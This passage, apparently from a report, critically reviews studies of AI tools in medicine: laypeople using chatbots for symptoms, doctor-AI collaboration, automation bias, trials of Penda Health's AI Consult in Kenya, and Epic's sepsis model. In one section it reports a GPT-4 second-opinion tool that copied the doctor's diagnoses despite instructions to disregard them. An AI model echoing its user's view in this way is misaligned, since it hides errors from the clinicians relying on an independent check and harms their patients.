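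The control group was clearly better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's would be. The paper's abstract understates this gap by describing the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both measures. On their project's website, however, Bean and colleagues conclude that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment." The experiment supports that conclusion for naming the illness but not for choosing care, which matters more to a patient's safety.

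Participants who had used GPT-4o were nonetheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes, so a developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Where the information went missing

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested alone and 69% of the time in conversations with participants, but fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included one. The larger drop was therefore between the conversation and the final answer. Part of the overall drop may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named five would have had more chances to match.

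The researchers read 30 of the 1,800 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information the chatbot needed, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant given the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked, since patients often don't know which symptoms are important.

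The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, a chatbot gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In another two, a chatbot focused on a minor term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two participants given a scenario of bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only one of the two had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed, so the case is partly one of missing information. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the three symptoms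 they both reported can together also mean meningitis.

Participants then had to choose among good and bad suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did only slightly better than they would have by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Some judged the suggestions by the chatbot's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Thirty conversations are too few to tell how common each fault was, but the figures on suggested conditions come from the whole experiment.

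### Simulated patients

Recruiting people takes time and money, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues checked whether simulated users would have predicted their result. They had GPT-4o act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three chatbots about the same scenarios, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, much more often than the real participants did. They also behaved too uniformly, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

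An optimistic simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers tested this by fitting a line through the scores for each scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another, people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of care. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which is effectively no relationship. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but they give a developer no reason to trust the simulation.

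Models' scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting how well users would do. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of the matching questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct.

Later simulators have similar faults outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing. A developer could reasonably use simulated patients to find crude faults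 early, since a chatbot that fails a cooperative user will probably fail a confused one. Success with simulated patients is much weaker evidence of how a chatbot will do with real ones.

### Old models and imaginary symptoms

All three models in the Oxford experiment are more than two years old. Working alone, they could already name conditions 94.9% of the time, so a more knowledgeable model could add only about five points. Their age matters more for the choice of care, which they got right only 56.3% of the time. The newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested chose an acceptable level of care for about four in five of the Mount Sinai vignettes, although on a different scale.

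Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health also usually asks for more information, which could recover some of the symptoms that users leave out. Questions alone would not help someone choose between a right and a wrong suggestion, but a chatbot that made fewer wrong suggestions would. The 34.5% is therefore a poor guide to today's products. A more lasting reason to test new models with people is that examination scores and simulations failed to predict users' results. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a completed trial that also compared people using a language model with people using an ordinary internet search.

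The participants were also acting. They earned £2.25 and had nothing to fear from a wrong answer. Someone with real gallstones can feel where it hurts and answer questions that no scenario writer anticipated, so real patients might give chatbots better information, but fear and pain could just as easily make their descriptions worse. The control group was acting too, so acting could explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions only if it interferes with a conversation more than with a web search. That is possible, because a searcher can recognise a matching description on a web page without having to compose one.

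The strength of the control group also matters. Its members had free access to a good public health website, and the illnesses were common. A chatbot might compare better in a country without such a website, or for a rare disease.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that doctors who had a language model did not reason significantly better about written cases than doctors without one, and did worse than the model alone. Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they might have been expected to get more out of a model.

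In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the same cases and scoring to test whether a better working arrangement would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its view with the doctor's and criticise both. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise those answers. Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from.

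Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who saw it second averaged 82%, and those with ordinary resources averaged 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6), but the researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most directly affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1 to 16.

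The 75% is the average score for the second-opinion doctors' answers before they consulted the AI, not the score of a separate group. It is a reasonable comparison for the doctors who saw the AI first, because the study randomly assigned doctors to the two groups, though in whole sessions of up to five rather than individually. Comparing the second-opinion doctors with themselves is less fair, because their rise from 75% to 82% includes any gain from looking at the case again. Consulting the AI also made some answers worse. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

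The AI's second opinion was less independent than it appeared. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 cases where the doctor went first, compared with one of the 29 where the AI did. Everett and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model copied the doctor's view, despite instructions to disregard it. This is a serious fault, because a second opinion is most valuable when the first is wrong. A designer could avoid it by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has finished.

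The AI alone did about equally well in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement that the earlier trial had not found. But only 8% of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so practice may explain part of the gain.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a similar benefit in a more realistic setting, simulated consultations in which doctors had to take the history themselves. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with live AI assistance and 65% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 12.3 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 22.6. These results are good evidence that doctors can benefit from AI, but it is less clear whether doctors improve on what the AI achieves alone. Wang, Zhang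 and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials of this kind and found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform the AI alone.

### Following wrong advice

Unlike the radiologists who gave AI too little weight, people with automation bias accept its advice despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

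| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The harm in a clinic would depend on how often the AI errs. If these radiologists behaved the same way with an AI that was right 70% of the time, as it was for the last 40 mammograms, they would rate about 71% of mammograms correctly. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would rate about 80% correctly. To decide whether such an AI does more good than harm, we would also need to know how accurate the radiologists are without it.

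Language models produce similar effects. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, could consult GPT-4o about six invented cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sound suggestions or ones with deliberately planted serious errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower despite their training.

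*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases, and the model's advice contained serious planted errors in three of them. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three other language models. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

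This shows that doctors will check advice more critically when a warning shows them where to look. The experiment probably overstates the benefit in practice, because the warning light is also AI advice and can be wrong. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted, but they may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green. Qazi and colleagues also put errors in half of the cases, and doctors may stop looking for errors if only one case in a hundred contains one.

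Over-reliance may also be weaker in real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" against direct copying, which seems too strong. The cases that matter are those where the chatbot's assessment is wrong, and a doctor could copy a few of those assessments without changing the general character of the notes.

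### One session, no consequences

Most of these experiments took each participant about an hour or less and used invented patients or written cases, so nobody had to live with the consequences of a decision. Ticking "ambulance" on a form takes less resolve than calling one at night, and a doctor in an experiment doesn't have other patients waiting.

A single session also can't show the effects of months of use. Doctors might learn which cases the AI tends to get wrong, and so become better at overruling it. They might instead check its advice less after a long run of good advice, or lose skills they no longer practise. Patients might learn what to tell a chatbot, or use it when they once would have called a doctor. An experiment could follow people for longer, but they would also change in other ways, and the model might be replaced partway through.

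Effects on patients are also hard to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to a model and more clinically meaningful outcomes, such as deaths, which many other things affect. Seventy doctors were enough to detect a ten-point improvement in diagnostic scores, but a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.8%.

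## Studies in working clinics

Experiments with written cases can show whether AI improves a decision, but only studies with real patients can show whether anyone gets better as a result. Researchers in clinics use process measures, which score what clinicians did or wrote, such as whether they recorded the right diagnosis, and outcome measures, which score what happened to the patient. Process measures need far fewer patients, but an improvement in one matters little if the patients fare no better. Two studies of one tool at the same Kenyan clinics reached different conclusions, largely because the first relied on process measures and the second on an outcome.

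### AI Consult and the 2025 study

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a doctor's training. Each time an officer finishes a section of the electronic medical record, such as the patient's symptoms or the diagnosis, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means there are comments the officer may open, and red brings up a warning the officer must acknowledge before going on, though the officer still makes every decision.

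*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda had randomly given the tool, AI Consult, to half the officers in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than officers without it.

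These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The panel therefore found a treatment error in more than half of ordinary visits, so either the care was poor or the standard was strict. When two doctors rated the same note, they agreed on whether it contained an error only slightly more often than they would have by chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Since the raters didn't know which group a note came from, their disagreements probably made the difference between the groups look smaller rather than creating it.

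A more serious weakness is that the raters saw only the notes. If an officer asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, a rater may count an error, and a prompt to write it down would remove that error without changing the patient's care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking and examination errors, where this seems most likely to happen.

Two OpenAI models also graded the notes. By their grading, there were 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% fewer by the doctors' grading. The models may grade notes more generously when a third OpenAI model's suggestions shaped them, so the doctors' figure is safer to rely on.

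These improvements came from the tool and a management campaign together. In the first month, when officers had AI Consult but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Early on, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. (Penda knew this for officers without the tool because the software ran silently in the background of their visits.) Managers then coached the officers who had AI Consult, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote it and told each officer how they ranked against the others. The share of visits ending with an unresolved alert fell to 20% in that group and stayed at 40% in the other. A clinic that bought only the software might therefore see much less than the 13% reduction in errors.

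Penda also called patients eight days after their visits. Of those whose officer had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, selected the panel of doctors and took part in the analysis.

### The 2026 trial

A more rigorous test of outcomes, with follow-up of nearly every patient, began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports this trial, which took place at all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but had no role in the trial. Several Penda staff co-wrote both papers. The tool was almost the same but used a later release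 of GPT-4o, and this time nobody offered officers extra incentives to follow its advice.

The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors who did not know the patient's group judged each reported event.

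| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failure | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |
| Hospitalised or died | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure with AI Consult were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Since the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that the tool reduces treatment failure. It did confirm that the notes improve. When doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

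Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients because officers carry what they learn from the tool into later visits. If the tool were switched on or off at random for each visit, patients in the control group would benefit from what officers had learned with it on. Korom and colleagues had seen such learning. Over their study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult and hardly changed in the other group.

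That learning may also have weakened the trial. Half of Penda's officers had been using AI Consult until a few days before the trial began, and an earlier version had been available on request since February 2024. Many officers in the control group had probably picked up habits from it, which would make the two groups more alike and the tool's effect harder to see.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

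The raw percentages are slightly worse with AI Consult, while the adjusted odds ratio favours it. A simple example with invented numbers shows how both can be correct. Suppose the tool prevents a quarter of treatment failures at each of two clinics, but most of its users work at the clinic with the sicker patients:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,100 (3.0%) |
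| Clinic with healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics together | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because the overall result also depends on which clinics the officers with the tool happened to work in. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The actual trial had a similar imbalance. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but the trial randomised 103 officers rather than thousands of patients, so large differences could remain by chance. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The uneven spread across clinics is a likely cause, and a few busy officers with many treatment failures could have contributed.

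The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect because it compares patients within the same clinics, and the researchers used it in their main analysis. It is still imprecise. In absolute terms, they estimate that AI Consult prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one caused. They also report that results at 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

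The University of Birmingham's announcement of the trial, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives only the raw figures of 2.2% and 2.0%. A reader could easily conclude that the tool, if anything, did slight harm.

### A thousand red alerts

The trial's panel of doctors also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied red alerts. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate (494 definitely and 424 mostly) and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate (31 somewhat and 11 plainly). They were neutral about the other 40.

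Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, so it must have faulted many officers who had partly followed the advice. This suggests that Penda could gain more by getting officers to act on good alerts than by improving the advice, which fits the effect of the coaching in the 2025 study. But officers who followed every alert would also act on the 4% that were unsound. If 35% of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits drew a red alert and 4% of those alerts were unsound, this would affect about 5,600 visits a year.

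A review of red alerts also can't show how many errors the tool missed. It gives something like a positive predictive value, but no estimate of sensitivity. The 2025 study gives a rough idea of the misses, since raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's final rating of the treatment was green.

Agweyu and colleagues call AI Consult "safe" in the trial's abstract, which is a stronger claim than the data support. No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool, but only 31 patients in the main analysis were hospitalised or died. The researchers themselves warn in the discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and that finding no difference does not establish equal safety.

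### Better notes and the size of a trial

Notes can improve while outcomes barely change. Raters in 2025 found treatment errors in more than half of the control visits, but only 2% of control patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of what doctors count as an error therefore does no visible harm within two weeks, often because the patient would have recovered anyway. Some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure, would also take longer than that to appear.

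If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and all errors were equally dangerous, the 13% reduction in errors would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. The fall would be smaller if some failures had other causes, or larger if the tool was especially good at catching dangerous errors. A fall to 1.8% is therefore a realistic hope for a tool like this, and it would matter to a network with hundreds of thousands of visits a year.

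Detecting it would take an enormous trial. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. For 2.0% and 1.8%, the part in square brackets is 0.0373 and the squared difference is 0.000004, which gives about 73,000 patients per group. Agweyu and colleagues had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. That needs only about 2,300 per group, because the difference is five times as large and the required number shrinks with its square. It was an optimistic target, since it assumed that an advisory tool could prevent half of all treatment failures.

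Randomising by officer raises the required sample sizes further, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The researchers allowed for this with a design effect of 1.5, which would raise the 73,000 to about 110,000 per group.

Penda could not reach that precision by running the trial for longer. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer implies a correlation of about 0.0056 between patients of the same officer. At that correlation, 51 officers can never supply more information than about 9,000 independent patients would (51 divided by 0.0056), however many people they treat. A trial able to detect a fall to 1.8% would need more than 400 officers in each group, and so several networks of Penda's size. The researchers considered extending the trial to measure deaths and hospital admissions, but decided against it after a simulation suggested that they would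 need over 100,000 patients.

### Reviewers who had met the patients

The Kenyan evidence for better care comes mostly from doctors who reviewed notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested in Nigeria whether doctors who only read the notes reach the same verdict as doctors who have examined the patient.

At two clinics in the city of Kano, 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. The patient then saw a physician, who examined and treated them independently. Afterwards the physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. A software error meant that the order of the two plans was random only for patients seen after 25 February 2025. The physicians'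 ratings therefore cover about 450 of the 660 patients.

The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the model helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

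Academic doctors from a university and teaching hospital then read the notes of 59 patients. The researchers had picked patients for whom the physicians had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. The table gives the change in the share of plans with each problem after the model's comments, in percentage points:

| | Physicians, about 450 patients | Physicians, 59 selected patients | Academic doctors, same 59 patients |
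|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | −0.9 | −3.6 | −15.8 |
| Risk of short-term harm | −1.8 | −5.0 | −12.5 |
| Risk of long-term harm | −0.9 | −6.5 | −8.4 |

Only the academic doctors' figures are statistically significant. Both groups rated the same 59 patients, so the unusual selection of patients can't explain their disagreement, but the size of that disagreement is uncertain with so few patients. The two groups' verdicts on long-term harm are fairly close.

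Much of the difference concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often prompted health workers to address it, and the academic doctors gave this more credit than the physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have better understood the long-term risks, and that the physicians, having talked to the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work. Either set of ratings could be more accurate, depending on which explanation is right.

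To check the plans without relying on anyone's opinion, the researchers ran laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia on patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, which saved effort. They also added 27 anaemia tests, of which only one (4%) was positive. Since 11% of the patients screened had anaemia, the comments led health workers to test the wrong people. Neither detection of the three illnesses nor the match between illness and treatment improved significantly.

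In one revision, a health worker deleted a malaria test that would have been positive and kept the malaria drugs. The model had advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before giving treatment.

Health workers were also poor at separating good advice from bad. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Of the suggestions that health workers followed, 58% brought the plan closer, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random. However, the physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since the physicians ordered no test for most of the patients with anaemia.

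These results weaken the case that better-rated notes in Nairobi meant better care, but they don't refute it. Health workers in Kano had less training than Penda's officers, saw patients they would usually refer to a doctor, and knew their plans would not be carried out. They also got the model's comments after writing a full plan, whereas AI Consult gives warnings during the visit, when an officer can still ask the patient another question.

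### A study without a comparison group

Before a trial, researchers often run a feasibility study to find out whether patients and staff will use a tool and whether it poses any obvious danger. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study of Google's AMIE, a chatbot that takes a patient's medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. Patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and their doctor received the transcript. A second doctor watched every conversation live and was told to stop it if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the chatbot's advice could cause harm.

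Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study published in The Lancet in October 2026, in which 98 of the 114 enrolled patients completed both the chat and the appointment. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits.

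No stops in 98 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients, those with mental health complaints and those whose main language was not English. Because the chatbot was supervised and the patients were selected in this way, the result is weak evidence of how the public would fare with a chatbot alone.

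The lack of a comparison group matters most for claims of benefit. An earlier version of the paper, covering 100 completed chats, reports that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. But the final diagnosis came from the patients' records, and their doctors had received AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced what a doctor wrote down, it also raised AMIE's score. Raters judged the doctors' and AMIE's diagnoses to be of similar quality, but because the doctors had received the list, this did not compare AMIE with doctors working without it. Google's notice of the publication, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), claims a possible benefit in its title. Testing that claim would require similar patients who saw their doctors without AMIE.

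### Whether trials are too slow

An AI model may be obsolete by the time a trial of it is published. The Health Foundation, a British charity, says existing evaluation methods are often too slow and expensive to guide decisions as health services adopt new technology. The Kenyan trial seems to fit this criticism, since the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, when GPT-4o was already well behind the leading models.

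The trial itself took less than half of that time. The researchers enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two more weeks. They submitted the paper five months after the last patient enrolled, and the journal accepted it five and a half months later. The AMIE study, which had 98 patients and no comparison group, also took about 11 months to get from its last patients to publication in The Lancet. Researchers could therefore save more time by publishing early results than by giving up randomisation.

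The model's age also matters less if the model was not the main obstacle. GPT-4o's advice in red alerts was already sound 92% of the time, and officers often did not follow all of it. A newer model might catch more of the errors that AI Consult missed, but officers would still have to act on its advice, and most of their patients would still recover without it.

One reply to the complaint is to evaluate without randomising. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* reviews 13 evaluations of AI in the English health service, of which only two were designed as randomised trials. The others compared results before and after a tool arrived. NHS England recommends such designs partly because they allow developers to update the technology during the evaluation. But evaluators can then mistake the effects of other changes in the same period for effects of the tool. At Penda,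 for example, officers' adherence to treatment guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year of the arrival of an older, rule-based reminder system. Penda was running other quality programmes at the time, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the software caused.

Updates to a tool do not rule out randomisation either. Penda kept improving AI Consult during the first month of the 2025 study, while officers stayed in their randomly assigned groups. Such a trial measures the benefit of access to a tool that its makers maintain, which is what a clinic buys, but nobody can credit the result to a particular version.

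A second reply is rapid evaluation, which gets answers sooner partly by asking easier questions. After NHS England funded AI for reading chest scans in 66 hospital organisations, researchers interviewed staff and suppliers from March to September 2024 for *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. Their findings can help other hospitals buy and install such tools. According to Nuffield Trust's *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, a second phase would examine whether the tools improved care, how cost-effective they were and how patients experienced them. A health service that expands a programme after the first phase does so without knowing whether it works. England plans to invest £10 billion in AI over three years, according to BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need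 to build the evidence*, which calls for decisions as transparent as those on new medicines.

The third reply is to rely on process measures. A trial would need fewer than 1,000 notes in each group, before allowing for clustering, to detect the 2025 reduction in treatment errors, compared with 73,000 patients to detect the matching fall in treatment failure. But the result depends on which process researchers measure. In the Kenyan trial, general ratings of diagnoses and plans improved, while more specific measures did not. Among patients with a fever, for instance, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with AI Consult and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The numbers were small, so the trial may have missed effects on prescribing. Even so, a developer who could choose between these measures after the trial could report either a success or a failure.

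Process measures are most convincing when other research has already linked them to patients' health, as with prescribing a drug known to prevent deaths. A general rating of a plan lacks that evidence, and the Nigerian study shows that it can vary between raters.

Researchers could instead measure outcomes in a smaller trial by studying patients who are more likely to do badly. If treatment would otherwise fail in 20% of patients, detecting the same relative improvement, a fall to 18%, takes about 6,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering. The result would apply only to people that ill, and a tool that helps them might not help the many primary care patients who would recover anyway.

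## Studies of AI already in use in hospitals

Hospital records cover patients whom a trial would exclude, staff who never volunteered for research, and far more people than a trial could afford to enrol. The Kenyan trial followed 9,691 patients in one network of clinics, while one study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff about dangerous infections, covers 227,091 visits in four American health systems. Researchers can use records from that many places to find out whether a model works well in one hospital and badly in another, or gets worse when the patients change. They have much more difficulty finding out what would have happened without the model.

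Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model to give earlier warning. Every 15 minutes, the model turns each patient's records into a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic holds 41.3% of the American market for inpatient records, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

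### Version 1

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version, based on three sites. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests on 922,754 patients and got an AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). Results at the 11 sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's reported range.

The pooled AUC of 0.65 rests on narrower evidence than the number of patients suggests. Nine of the 11 sites come from one study of a hospital network, and the other two results are both from the University of Michigan. Version 1 did better in a later study of four health systems, where Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A hospital could not have predicted the model's performance on its own patients from Epic's figure or the pooled one.

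A 2021 University of Michigan study, also led by Andrew Wong, illustrates what a low AUC meant on the wards. When set to alert at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, version 1 had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Of every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of those, missed 44 and raised false alarms in about 159 other stays. It caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The 7% is a better guide to the model's value than the 33%, because an alert about a patient already on antibiotics adds little.

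Epic's figures were so much higher partly because it defined sepsis differently, using billing codes alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that this definition is imprecise. A billing code applies to a whole stay and doesn't record when the sepsis began, so an alert can count as a success even if doctors had already started treatment.

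Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of this by Kamran and others. When the test included only scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

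Late alerts were also common at two emergency departments in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits from 2023. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. Within a six-hour window, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its positive predictive value was 7.6%. Counting any alert during the stay raises the sensitivity to 41.5%, but that figure includes the late alerts.

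### Version 2

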